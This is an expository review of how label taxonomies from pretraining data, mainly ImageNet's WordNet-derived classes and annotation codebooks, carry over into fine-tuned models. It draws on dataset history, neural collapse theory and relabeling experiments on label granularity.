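# How label taxonomies from pretraining datasets persist into fine-tuned and deployed models

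## What a label taxonomy is and where it could survive in a model

Most image classifiers, and many text classifiers, learn from examples that people have sorted into categories. These categories, along with any hierarchy and written definitions, make up the dataset's label taxonomy. For a new task, developers usually take a model already trained on a large dataset, a stage called pretraining, and adapt it, typically with less data and different categories. A hospital might start with a network trained to distinguish a thousand everyday things, many of them dog breeds, and retrain it to find fractures in X-rays. It is not obvious whether the dog breeds would still affect the retrained model, or how.

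### From a dictionary to a training set

The most studied taxonomy comes from WordNet, a database of English words built at Princeton University. Its basic unit is the synset, a group of synonyms that stands for one concept. Miller (1995), in *WordNet*, gives the example of the noun "leaf", which belongs to three synsets: the plant organ (with "foliage"), the sheet of paper (with "folio") and the hinged flap of a table. Most synsets carry a short definition. They also link to broader and narrower synsets, so that a sugar maple is a maple and a maple is a tree. Because a noun synset usually has only one broader synset directly above it, the nouns form a hierarchy. Miller and colleagues chose these relations because they apply widely in English and users can understand them without training in linguistics. They designed WordNet for language-processing programs and did not have photographs in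 mind.

In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) set out to illustrate most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun synsets with 500 to 1,000 photographs each. They searched for each synset's synonyms on image search engines, then widened the search with words from the parent synset ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and with translations into other languages. They then showed paid online workers the images, along with the synset's definition and a Wikipedia link, and asked them to vote yes or no on whether each image contained the thing defined. The workers were not offered alternative labels, as Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*. The taxonomy therefore came before the images and determined both what to search for and what question the workers answered.

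By August 2014 the collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 synsets, and researchers now call it ImageNet-21k. Each image has a single label, which may not be the most specific one that fits. *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (Ridnik, Ben-Baruch and colleagues) shows two photographs of cows, one labeled "cow" and the other "animal".

ImageNet-1k is a much smaller subset, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, and it is the one most vision researchers have used for pretraining. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers chose the classes for an annual competition. In every year, no class could be an ancestor of another in the hierarchy. In 2010 they drew synsets at random and then removed obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they changed 321 classes, because the competition now also asked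 programs to locate objects within the image. They removed "New Zealand beach" because a beach has no clear outline, and their notice on the ImageNet website gives classes under "plant" as another example. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test whether programs could make fine distinctions, and the list has not changed since.

### What the categories leave out and run together

This history explains some odd proportions. ImageNet-1k has 120 dog breeds, by Russakovsky and colleagues' count, but no general "person" class. Only three classes fall in WordNet's person branch (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), although *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2021) found at least one face in 17% of the images. Training on these labels rewards a network for telling a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier, but doesn't directly reward it for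 recognising that a person is in the image. The competition's organisers had a sensible reason to want many breeds, but someone building a dataset for another purpose would have chosen different classes.

Class names cause a separate problem when they are passed on without their WordNet synsets, because one name can refer to several concepts. ImageNet-1k, for example, has one class for the crane that is a bird and another for the crane that is a machine, each with its own synset. In *Semantically-Prompted Language Models Improve Visual Descriptions* (2023), a baseline that classifies images by comparing them with text scored 0% on the machine and 46% on the bird. Linking each class to its WordNet sense raised these figures to 76% and 78%. According to *On zero-shot recognition of generic objects* (2019), half of ImageNet's word labels also name some other WordNet concept. "Cairn", for instance,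 is both a pile of stones and a terrier.

The images do not always match the written definitions either. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a convex lens for focusing the sun's rays to start a fire, but the images in that class show ordinary sunglasses, which already have their own class. The "tiger cat" class should contain striped domestic cats, but when Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, an open-source model that matches images with text, on the training images of that class, it classified 23.8% of them as tigers. They consider this a fair estimate of the true share. An image model trained on ImageNet can therefore inherit only the categories as the workers applied them to photographs, which for some classes differ a good deal from WordNet's definitions.

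### Codebooks do the same job for text

Social scientists who sort news stories or party manifestos into categories record their taxonomy in a codebook, which defines each category for annotators, gives rules for what to include and exclude, and often provides examples. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) reproduces the entry for "riot" from a dataset on political violence in Pakistan. The entry defines a riot as a violent clash between sizeable groups, or an informally assembled crowd that turns violent, provided that neither side is a state force. In one of the codebook's examples, an angry mob beat up police officers after a raid on a gambling den, which annotators are to code as a "violent political demonstration" instead.

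Many English speakers would call that a riot. Political scientists call the broad everyday meaning of a category name its background concept. A project's own definition can differ from that meaning and from other projects' definitions, and projects disagree even about what counts as a protest. The labels still look like ordinary words, so a model trained on them without the codebook has to infer the exclusion for police from the examples, if it learns it at all.

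### How a pretrained model takes on a new task

An image classifier turns a picture x into a list of numbers f(x), called its features, and then a last layer turns the features into one score per class. ResNet-50, a standard network, has 2,048 features. For class k the last layer holds a list of weights wₖ and a constant bₖ, and the score is

sₖ = wₖ · f(x) + bₖ

A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and training adjusts the weights throughout the network to make the correct label more probable. The labels influence the features only through these scores, so training reinforces in f only what helps to separate the training classes.

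To adapt the network, a developer usually replaces the last layer, whose 1,000 sets of weights correspond to the 1,000 old classes, with a new one that has a set of weights for each new class. In fixed-feature transfer, the developer trains only this new layer and freezes everything before it. The old features then limit the result, because if f gives the same numbers for two pictures, no new last layer can tell them apart.

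Full fine-tuning lets every weight change, though not necessarily by much. The network can in principle rebuild its features for the new task, but it starts from the old ones, and the new dataset is usually much smaller than the pretraining dataset.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is an intermediate case. The developer freezes a large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The adapted layer then uses W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A together have 65,536 at rank 8. This saves a lot of memory. It also restricts each change to a few directions, though these may be enough to override previously learned behavior.

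Language models are pretrained to predict the next piece of text, without a list of classes. Developers then apply instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on instructions paired with good answers. For an annotation task, the instruction can contain the whole codebook and a document, and the good answer is the label that a human coder chose. The model writes the category's name as ordinary text, so developers usually don't need to replace its last layer.

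### Four places where a taxonomy could survive

The output list is the easiest place to see a taxonomy survive. If a developer deploys a classifier with its original last layer, it can only output the old classes. Most of the pretrained models in WekaDeeplearning4j, a university software toolkit, use the same thousand ImageNet classes, according to its *IMAGENET 1000 Class List*. Hugging Face's *imagenet 1k* dataset card explains that the class numbers follow the sorted WordNet synset identifiers, which is why class 0 is the tench, a freshwater fish. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, by Peychev, Müller and colleagues, gives an example of a classifier labeling something outside the list. A photograph showed two blue-cheeked butterflyfish, a species with no class in ImageNet-1k, and the classifier labeled it "rock beauty", a reef fish that does have one. Replacing the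 last layer removes the old output list completely.

The features are harder to inspect, and they remain when the last layer is removed. A network pretrained to separate dog breeds may keep fine detail about coats and muzzles that a fracture detector does not need. It may also have lost differences within a class, a tendency theorists call class collapse, and a later task might need those differences.

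A taxonomy can also influence a model through the selection of its training data, even if no label reaches the model. OpenAI's CLIP learned from images and their captions instead of from classes, but in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) included WordNet's synsets among the search terms they used to gather those images. Neither changing the last layer nor training without labels removes this influence.

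Language models add associations with category names. The word "riot" appears many times in a model's training text before the model is given a codebook, and the name alone may steer its answer. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, 2026) tested how well models code political events from label names alone. Four open-source models averaged a macro-F1 of 0.457, compared with 0.633 when they had clearer definitions, examples and rules. (Macro-F1 is an accuracy measure that counts rare and common categories equally, with 1 as a perfect score.) The names therefore carry a good deal of information, but these figures do not show whether it comes from an earlier annotation scheme or just from English.

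### What a study has to rule out

A language model's use of a category name may reflect the word's ordinary meaning rather than a label taxonomy from its training data. If a model labels the attack on the police as a riot, against the codebook, it may have absorbed another project's definition, or it may be following the usual meaning of "riot". Cases where the old taxonomy departs from common usage help distinguish these explanations. For example, ImageNet's class "sorrel" contains horses of a certain colour, while most people know the word as a plant. Kisel and colleagues found that OpenCLIP recognised 0% of the class's images from the name "sorrel" and 98% from "common sorrel horse", so on that word, at least, the model followed common usage rather than ImageNet's.

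Bias in the sampled examples can also look like inheritance. In ImageNet-1k's validation set, which researchers use for testing, 34 of the 50 "planetarium" images show the same building in Buenos Aires. The training images are more varied but also include the building many times. If a model came to expect planetariums to look like that one, the cause would be the photographs, and the category "planetarium" could still be sound. The two causes are harder to distinguish when the taxonomy determined which photographs to collect. A study can still isolate the effect of the labels by keeping the images fixed and changing only the categories.

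The remaining alternative explanation is structure in the world that any good model would find. Terriers look alike, so a network's features may place them close together, much as WordNet does, because of their appearance. An experiment by Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2021), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning*, shows how easily this kind of structure can be mistaken for an effect of the labels. They ranked classes from ImageNet-21k by their WordNet distance from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k and split them into five groups of 1,000. Then they froze 31 pretrained models and trained a new last layer for each group. Accuracy fell steadily with distance for every model.

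The old labels may not explain this drop, because accuracy also fell for the ten of the 31 models that had pretrained on the ImageNet-1k images with methods that do not use the labels. The distant classes may just be harder to tell apart, or the choice of pretraining images may be responsible. A more suggestive result is that, as the distance grew, the models pretrained without labels tended to do better relative to a ResNet-50 that had used them, and several beat it in all five groups. Training on the labels may therefore have reduced accuracy on unfamiliar classes. But those models differ from the ResNet-50 in their whole training method, so the labels are only one possible cause.

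## Theory: why class labels shape features and why fine-tuning leaves traces

Sariyildiz and colleagues compared finished models, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the labels from everything else in training. Theorists instead study small networks trained on simple data, where they can follow training step by step. Their results suggest two reasons why a pretraining taxonomy could persist in a model after fine-tuning. Labels affect which differences between images the features encode, and later training changes some parts of a network far less than others.

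### How a class shrinks to a point

Training continues to change a network's features after it classifies every training image correctly, because the usual loss (cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label) can always fall a little further. The loss falls when an image's features f(x) move in a direction that raises the score of the correct class relative to the others. This direction is nearly the same for two images of the same class, and the gradient is larger for the image with the lower probability, so its probability tends to catch up with the other's. Feature differences that don't affect the scores don't affect the loss, but gradient training tends to end at solutions with small weights, which limit these differences. Over a long run, the features of all the training images in a class converge toward their average.

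Papyan, Han and Donoho described this end state in 2020 and called it neural collapse. They also found that the class averages move as far apart as possible, at equal distances from one another. The term class collapse comes from work on supervised contrastive learning, a training method that directly pulls together the features of images with the same label and pushes apart those of images with different labels. Researchers measure collapse by dividing the spread of features around their class average by the spread of the class averages around the overall average. A value of zero means complete collapse.

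Suppose a network is trained on images of dogs and cats, each either fluffy or smooth-haired, and the only labels are "dog" and "cat". Early in training, the network has one feature for species and one for coat.

| Subclass | Label | Features early on | Features after collapse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluffy dog | dog | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Smooth dog | dog | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Fluffy cat | cat | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) |
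| Smooth cat | cat | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |

A developer now freezes the network and trains a new last layer to recognise fluffy dogs. The layer's score is w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + b, which equals w₁ + b for every dog, fluffy or smooth, whatever the weights. A more complex classifier would not help, because it would receive the same two numbers for both kinds of dog. With equal numbers of the four subclasses, the best any classifier can do is pick one subclass at each point, which is right half the time. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) makes the same calculation for ten classes pooled into "animals" and "objects", where the maximum accuracy is 20%.

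Real networks do not reach this limit on new images. Hui and colleagues trained several standard networks on five image datasets until the training loss was almost zero. The training images usually came close to collapse, but the test images stayed spread out in every case. Complete collapse of test images onto the correct points would be very strange, because it would mean that a network trained on, say, ten examples could give the best possible label for any new image.

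Partial collapse may still reduce accuracy after fine-tuning. In a second experiment, Hui and colleagues pooled eight classes of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, into animals and objects. They trained a ResNet-18 on 20,000 images with these two labels and saved copies along the way. Then they fine-tuned every weight of each copy on 10,000 other images with the original eight labels. The more collapsed copies were still less accurate after fine-tuning, and the same happened when the pretraining task was to label handwritten digits as odd or even. But collapse increases as training goes on, so other effects of longer training could also explain the lower accuracy.

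### Subclasses that a network learns and then loses

The labels alone do not make this outcome inevitable. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) analyses a linear model under a supervised contrastive loss, with data much like the dogs and cats above. Many settings of the weights reach the lowest possible loss, and some keep the subclasses separable on new images. Of these settings, the one with the smallest weights produces features from which a linear classifier can only guess the subclass. Xue and colleagues therefore conjecture that collapse results from the labels combined with gradient descent's tendency to find simple solutions.

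They also proved that gradient descent picks up the subclass feature early in training if the feature's average value over all images is large enough. This happens because the first steps follow the strongest direction among the class averages, and a feature with a large average forms part of that direction. In a simulation, the four groups were well separated at epoch 45 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and later merged into two.

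The proof covers only the early learning. The later unlearning was observed, including in a real network, but not proved. Xue and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes that are grouped into 20 broader ones, using only the 20 broad labels. The network's features became better at separating the 100 classes for about 200 epochs and then much worse. Accuracy on the 20 broad classes never fell, so a developer who tracked only that accuracy would have missed the decline.

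Adding a second loss, which ignores labels and trains the model to represent altered copies of the same image similarly, raised the final accuracy on the 100 classes from 26.1% to 41.4%. Both runs used the same photographs, so the detail was missing because of the training objective, not the choice of examples.

Earlier layers keep some of what the last one loses. *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (Xue, Gan and colleagues, 2024) studies the common practice of training a network with a few extra layers on top and then discarding them. For a small two-layer nonlinear network with suitable starting weights, it proves that the subclass feature fades to zero in the final output while its weight in the first layer stays above a fixed positive value. Once the second layer stops passing the feature on, the first layer's weight for it no longer affects the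 loss, so the gradient for that weight is zero and the weight stops changing.

They tested this on CIFAR-100 with ordinary supervised training on the 20 broad labels. A new classifier for the 100 fine classes scored 33.7% on the features below the extra layers and 29.7% on the features above them. For the 20 broad classes, the two scores were almost identical, at 53.1% and 53.2%. Hui and colleagues found a similar pattern in a preliminary experiment with a small network for handwritten digits, where the last hidden layer collapsed most and the first least. Full fine-tuning can use detail in these earlier layers that is unavailable to a new layer trained on the frozen final features.

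### What coarse and fine labels teach

In the experiments on class collapse, the network learned a difference and then lost it. Coarse labels can also prevent a network from learning a difference properly in the first place. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) presents a theory of this effect based on label granularity, meaning how finely a taxonomy divides its subject.

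The theory assumes that an image is a set of patches and that there are two broad classes, such as dog and cat, with k subclasses each. Some patches of a dog image contain a common feature that all dogs share, such as the shape of the ears. About as many contain a feature found only in that subclass, such as a poodle's coat, and the rest are noise. All features are equally strong and unrelated to one another (vectors of equal length at right angles). The network trains only on these "easy" images. A "hard" image, such as a close-up of fur, lacks its own class's common feature and contains subclass patches, some distracting noise and faint traces of the other class's common feature.

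At the start, the network responds about equally to every feature. Each time a feature appears in a training image, the gradient strengthens the neurons that detect it. Suppose there are 100 subclasses of dog but the only labels are "dog" and "cat". Dog ears appear in every dog image and a poodle's coat in one out of 100, so the ear detectors grow about 100 times as fast. Soon the ears alone are enough to give the right answer with high probability. The loss and gradients are then close to zero, so growth almost stops, leaving the response to the coat at about a hundredth of the response to the ears.

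Fine labels change how common each feature is within a class. The network now has a separate output for poodles, and the coat is as common as the ears among poodle images, so the detectors for both grow at a similar speed.

Hong and colleagues formalize this in two theorems about a two-layer network, where d is the dimension of a patch. With coarse labels, the error on easy images goes to zero as d grows, but the error on hard images stays above a fixed positive level for any number of training steps polynomial in d. With fine labels, both errors go to zero. The number of subclasses must be large enough to make their features rare, and for the second theorem it must not exceed d^0.4.

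The images are identical under both labelings, so the difference in the theorems is due to the labels alone. The theorems also make the generous assumptions that the old and new data come from the same distribution, the labels contain no mistakes, and every subclass feature helps tell dogs from cats. There is no real fine-tuning stage. Hong and colleagues get a dog-or-cat answer from the finely trained network by comparing its highest-scoring dog subclass with its highest-scoring cat subclass. They describe the all-easy training set as an exaggeration of what happens in practice. Finer labels are not always better. If every image had its own class, the network would have to rely on trivial details, and very fine labels made results worse in their experiments.

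This can be reconciled with the finding that networks learn subclasses early, because the two models differ in how rare the subclass features are. In the 2023 model by Xue and colleagues, every image is either fluffy or smooth, so the coat feature is present throughout the data. In Hong and colleagues' model, each subclass feature is missing from nearly all images. A network trained on coarse labels might therefore learn a two-way split and later lose it, but never respond strongly to any one of 100 breeds. For ImageNet-1k, the theory suggests that networks learn rich features for coats and muzzles and weaker ones for many differences between people.

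### Why fine-tuning leaves old weights in place

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, and a linear model shows exactly which of them it cannot change. Let the prediction for an input x be w · x, and let the loss be half the sum of squared errors over the target data. One gradient step of size η gives

w_new = w − η Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

The bracket is a single number, the error on example i. The whole change is therefore a weighted sum of the target inputs, and the set of all such sums is called their span. Now take any direction u at right angles to every target input, so that u · xᵢ = 0 for all i. Multiplying both sides by u removes the sum and leaves

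u · w_new = u · w

The same holds at every later step. It also holds for cross-entropy and any other loss that depends on the weights only through w · xᵢ.

Suppose pretraining ended at w = (1, 3), and the target data consist of the input (1, 0) with answer 2 and the input (2, 0) with answer 4. The errors are −1 and −2, so the gradient is −1 × (1, 0) − 2 × (2, 0) = (−5, 0). With η = 0.1, the weights move to (1.5, 3), then to (1.75, 3), and settle at (2, 3). The model then fits the target data perfectly, and the second weight is still 3.

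Nobody could detect the weight of 3 from the target data, because the input it multiplies is always zero there. But if the deployed model receives an input such as (1, 1), it predicts 5, while a model trained on the same data from initial weights of (0, 0) predicts 2.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, erodes the trace. After t steps the second weight is 3(1 − ηλ)^t, where λ is the strength of the decay. Xue and colleagues (2024) make a rough estimate with a shrinkage of one part in a million, applied 100 times, which would reduce 3 to 2.9997. But with η = 0.1, λ = 0.0001 and 100,000 steps, it would fall to about 1.1. Fine-tuning runs are usually short, which helps preserve the old weight.

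More varied target data shrink the second weight much faster. Adding the input (0, 1) with answer 0 makes it shrink by 10% per step, to about 0.015 after 50 steps. But the data have to vary enough along the second input axis. If the added input is (0, 0.1) instead, the weight shrinks by only 0.1% per step and is still about 2.85 after 50 steps.

In a deep network the argument holds exactly for the first layer, whose inputs are fixed. In later layers the inputs shift as the layers below them change, so a direction that is untouched at one step may not be at the next. Many image networks also apply their first layer to small patches, and even a modest set of photographs contains patches that vary at least a little in every direction. Traces in real networks are therefore more likely to come from slow directions than from frozen ones. (Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each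 weight separately, can also move weights outside the span, though in the example above the second weight would still stay at 3.)

The 3 could reflect the old labels or just the old photographs, and the derivation doesn't show which. The same ambiguity affects the experiments on bias transfer, in which fine-tuned image models keep quirks of their pretraining data.

### What a frozen encoder costs

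In fixed-feature transfer, the frozen part of the model, called the encoder, may leave out something that the new task needs. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, calculated the resulting error exactly for a simple case. Their encoder comes from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which unlabeled data vary most and keeps the top m of them. A linear regression then learns the target task from those m numbers, a procedure known as linear probing. As the data and dimensions grow, the squared distance between the learned rule and the true one approaches a sum of three terms:

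error = missing signal + leaked signal + variance

Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₂ and the encoder keeps only x₁. The weight of 1 on x₂ is missing signal, because no regression on x₁ can recover it. When labeled examples are too few, missing signal also includes directions that the encoder kept but the regression cannot determine. If x₂ tends to rise by 0.5 whenever x₁ rises by 1 in the target data, the regression gives x₁ a weight of 1.5 instead of 1. The extra 0.5 is leaked signal, a spurious weight on a feature that the encoder kept. The rest of x₂ acts as noise and adds to the variance.

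In this example, the missing part contributes 1² and the leak 0.5², for a total of 1.25. More labeled target data would reduce the variance but would not change the 1.25.

Full fine-tuning can reduce the leak because it can change the encoder. In the example, the probe's error on each training case is x₂ − 0.5x₁, which rises with x₂, so a gradient step on the encoder would begin to let x₂ through. Njaradi and colleagues expect that full fine-tuning could shrink or even eliminate the leak, but they do not prove it. They also point out that if the new last layer starts with small weights, the encoder may barely change, and the result for frozen features would remain a good approximation.

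The pretraining that Njaradi and colleagues analyze uses no class labels. Principal component analysis drops directions in which the data vary little, while class collapse drops directions that do not separate the pretraining classes. Their theorem therefore does not measure the harm done by a label taxonomy, although losing a needed direction from a frozen encoder affects the new layer in much the same way for either reason. They also find that keeping only a few directions gives the lowest error when unlabeled data are plentiful and labeled target data are scarce, provided that those directions are relevant to the task.

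### When collapse helps a new task

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, go further and argue that collapse is a reason why transfer works so well. For two classes with feature averages μ₁ and μ₂, they define

V = (Var₁ + Var₂) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

where Var is the spread of each class around its average. A small V means two tight clusters far apart, and a few examples are then enough to locate each cluster. Suppose there are k new classes with n examples each, and a classifier assigns every image to the nearest class average. Its expected error is at most 16(k − 1)V(1 + 1/n). For two classes, V = 0.01 and five examples each, this guarantees an error below about 19%.

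They then proved that if V is small for the old classes, it should also be small for new ones, given enough old classes and enough images of each. In experiments, they pretrained on 5 to 60 classes. With more pretraining classes, the new classes formed tighter clusters relative to the distances between them, and accuracy from five examples per class improved.

This seems to contradict what Hui and colleagues found. Part of the disagreement is over definitions, since Hui and colleagues count collapse on test data only if it happens with a fixed number of training examples, however few. The larger part is over which new classes each group considered. Galanti and colleagues assume that old and new classes are random draws from the same pool. A network trained on many kinds of animals and vehicles may well place horses and boats in separate clusters, even if it has seen neither. Hui and colleagues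 instead split the old classes into smaller ones. Training on the label "dog" does not push a network to separate fluffy dogs from smooth ones, and after collapse both have the same average. The distance in the denominator of V is then zero and the bound is useless. Galanti and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the averages of any two classes stay apart.

So collapse can help when the new classes lie alongside the old ones and harm when they are subclasses of them. Later measurements fit this reading. *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured collapse separately on the old and the new data. With frozen features, models whose features were more collapsed on the new task's classes transferred better. This is not very surprising, because a new last layer needs tight, well-separated clusters for the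 new classes.

On the old data the relation ran the other way, with less collapse going with better transfer up to a point. That point varied between set-ups, and Li and colleagues could not find a general rule for it. There has to be a limit because an untrained network's features vary a great deal within each class but do not separate the classes.

They also compared frozen features with full fine-tuning on several tasks. For a public pretrained ResNet-50, full fine-tuning raised accuracy on aircraft models from 44.8% to 83.5% but lowered it on cat and dog breeds from 90.9% to 86.3%. If this network had the usual ImageNet-1k pretraining, the contrast fits that dataset's taxonomy, which divides dogs finely but has only broad aircraft classes such as "airliner" and "warplane". The number of images would explain the contrast just as well, because ImageNet-1k also has far more pictures of dogs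 than of aircraft.

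## Experiments that change the classes used in pretraining

Researchers can isolate the effect of the labels by changing them while keeping the pictures the same. If the resulting networks differ reliably on a later task, the labels must be the cause. Other experiments add or remove whole classes along with their pictures. These show which parts of a dataset are useful, but not whether the labels or the pictures make them useful.

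In an early study, *What Makes ImageNet Good for Transfer Learning?* (2016), Huh, Agrawal and Efros varied the number of classes and the number of images per class. They made coarser labels by merging classes along the WordNet hierarchy. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues later adopted this method in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023).

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, report that Huh's group and another reached conflicting conclusions about whether the number of classes or the number of images per class matters more. They also describe an experiment in which Yosinski and colleagues split ImageNet into natural and man-made things and transferred a network trained on one half to the other. Freezing the first layer did no harm, but freezing later layers lowered accuracy substantially. Later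 layers therefore seem more specific to the pretraining data, although the two halves differed in their images as well as their classes.

### The same photographs under coarser labels

Hong and colleagues, whose theory predicts that coarse labels leave rare features weak, also tested the effect of label granularity on real photographs. They labeled about 12.7 million training images from ImageNet-21k in six ways. The finest set of labels used the original 21,843 classes. The other five replaced each image's label with the synset one, two, four, six or nine steps up the WordNet hierarchy. One step up, for example, "sugar maple" became "maple".

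A vision transformer (ViT-B/16, which processes an image as a sequence of patches) was pretrained on each set of labels. It was then adapted to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, either with frozen features or by full fine-tuning.

| Steps up the hierarchy | Pretraining classes | Accuracy with frozen features | Accuracy after full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 21,843 | 81.45% | 82.51% |
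| 1 | 5,995 | 78.33% | 81.28% |
| 2 | 2,281 | 75.66% | 80.26% |
| 4 | 519 | 68.95% | 77.53% |
| 6 | 160 | 63.65% | 75.53% |
| 9 | 38 | 57.35% | 72.75% |

Accuracy fell at every step, although the pretraining images stayed the same. Hong and colleagues pretrained only one network per set of labels, because each run took up to two days on 64 of Google's TPU chips. But chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large and regular.

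The two accuracy columns also suggest how far fine-tuning can undo the effect of coarse pretraining labels. With frozen features, the network pretrained on 38 classes was 24.1 percentage points behind the one pretrained on 21,843. Full fine-tuning reduced the gap to 9.8 points after only eight passes through the ImageNet-1k training images. The gap also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. It was 27.2 points at the lowest of the four rates tested and about 8.7 at the highest. The three networks pretrained on the coarsest labels did best at the highest rate, so larger steps or a longer run might have reduced their disadvantage further.

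The remaining gap might exist because the fine-tuned network still groups images by the 38 old categories, or because pretraining never gave it features for telling similar things apart and eight passes were too few to learn them. Accuracy on the new task looks the same in both cases, so the gap is not evidence that the old categories are still present in the network. Relabeling experiments can show that labels affect how useful a pretrained network is, but finding the old categories requires testing the fine-tuned network.

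The target task also favours the finest labels here. ImageNet-21k contains the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, so its finest labels already cover the distinctions that the later task needs, while coarser labels merge many of them. This merging can cancel the benefit of a much larger dataset. The same type of network reaches 77.91% when trained on ImageNet-1k alone, slightly more than after pretraining on 519 broad classes with about ten times as many images. Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023) point this out in *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, an earlier version of the same study.

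### When finer classes help

Fine labels can help even if the later task is very coarse. In another test on ImageNet-21k by Hong and colleagues, the task was only to decide whether a picture shows a living thing. Pretraining on all 21,843 classes followed by full fine-tuning gave an error of 6.56%, compared with 7.90% for a network that used the yes-or-no labels in both stages.

The order reversed when the features were frozen, with the network pretrained on the fine classes reaching 87.5% accuracy and the one pretrained on the yes-or-no labels reaching 91.7%. A new last layer answering a yes-or-no question can only draw one flat boundary through the space of features. Pretraining on thousands of separate classes evidently did not place nearly all living things on one side of such a boundary. Ten epochs of full fine-tuning were enough to fix this. A fine taxonomy can therefore lower accuracy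 when a developer freezes the network, even if it raises accuracy when the developer fine-tunes the whole network.

Hong and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled comparison on iNaturalist 2021, a collection of photographs of living things labeled by biological classification. They used the same 500,000 photographs for pretraining and full fine-tuning, and varied only the pretraining labels. The final task was always to assign a photograph to one of 11 broad groups of organisms. Besides the biological classes, they tried random classes and classes made by grouping photographs with similar CLIP features, either within each of the 11 groups or across the whole dataset.

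| Pretraining labels | Number of classes | Error on the 11 groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 11 groups themselves | 11 | 5.25% |
| Biological classes | 1,103 | 4.79% |
| Clusters within each group | 1,408 | 5.24% |
| Clusters across the whole dataset | 1,408 | 5.60% |
| Random classes | 1,408 | 6.10% |

The differences are small, but the standard deviation between repeated runs was only about 0.05 points. The two kinds of cluster and the random classes each numbered 1,408, so the number of classes cannot explain why their results differ. The results depend on what the classes group together, and bad groupings gave worse results than using no finer labels.

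This is also some of the best evidence that a human taxonomy adds something beyond structure that a good model would find anyway. CLIP's clusters reflect visual similarity, and the biological classes still gave a lower error than the clusters within each group. Unequal cluster sizes do not seem to be the reason, because making the clusters more equal brought no meaningful improvement. (CLIP's idea of similarity may not be the best one for organisms, of course.)

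Making the labels finer reduced the error only up to about 1,000 biological classes. With 6,485 classes, the error was essentially unchanged at 4.84%. Giving every photograph its own class raised it to 6.54% on average, with large differences between runs.

Finer classes did not help on ImageNet-1k itself. That dataset has no finer human labels, so Hong and colleagues used CLIP's features to split each of its 1,000 classes into two, four or eight clusters. They pretrained a ResNet-50 on these clusters and fine-tuned it on the original classes. Its error was 23.4% to 23.8%, depending on the clusters, compared with 23.3% for a network that used the original labels in both stages.

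Hong and colleagues blame the small number of images per class, since ImageNet-1k has only about a thousand per class before splitting. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because splitting every class in two leaves about 640 images per class, and the 21,843 classes that worked well in the first experiment average fewer than 600. Random splits into 2,000 classes gave the same error as the clusters, 23.4%, so the clusters may have added no distinctions useful for recognising the original classes.

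### Coarser labels and unfamiliar cameras

Pretraining labels might also affect how well a fine-tuned network classifies pictures unlike the photographs used for fine-tuning. Ramanujan and colleagues tested this with iWildCam, a dataset of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. They fine-tuned networks of several designs on about 130,000 photographs of 182 animal species, then tested the networks on new pictures from the same cameras and from cameras in other places.

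Networks that do better on the familiar cameras usually do better on the unfamiliar ones too, and the relation is close to a straight line. A network's effective robustness is how far it lies above that line. For example, if networks with a macro-F1 of 0.45 on familiar cameras typically score 0.30 on unfamiliar ones, a network that scores 0.45 and 0.35 has an effective robustness of 0.05. On iWildCam, networks pretrained on ImageNet lie clearly above the line for networks trained from scratch.

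Ramanujan and colleagues merged ImageNet-1k's classes into 232, 85, 37, 17 and 5 broader ones and pretrained networks on each set. Robustness was highest with all 1,000 classes and slightly lower with 232. It fell no further with 85 or 37 classes, but dropped noticeably again with 17. Even with five classes, the fine-tuned networks were significantly more robust than networks trained from scratch.

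The number of images had a larger effect. Pretraining on 25,000 images gave a clear benefit, while pretraining on 5,000 gave roughly none. With the total fixed at 60,000 images, using a quarter as many classes and four times as many images per class made no difference.

Whether the pretraining classes were animals or objects also made little difference. Ramanujan and colleagues pretrained some networks only on ImageNet's roughly 400 animal classes and others only on its roughly 600 object classes, with about 600,000 images in each set. After fine-tuning on wildlife images, both groups were about equally robust, and the animal group had only slightly higher F1 scores. About 1% of ImageNet images have both an animal and an object label, too few to explain the similarity. If the pretraining categories strongly influenced how a fine-tuned network handles unfamiliar images, one would expect the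 two groups to differ more on an animal task.

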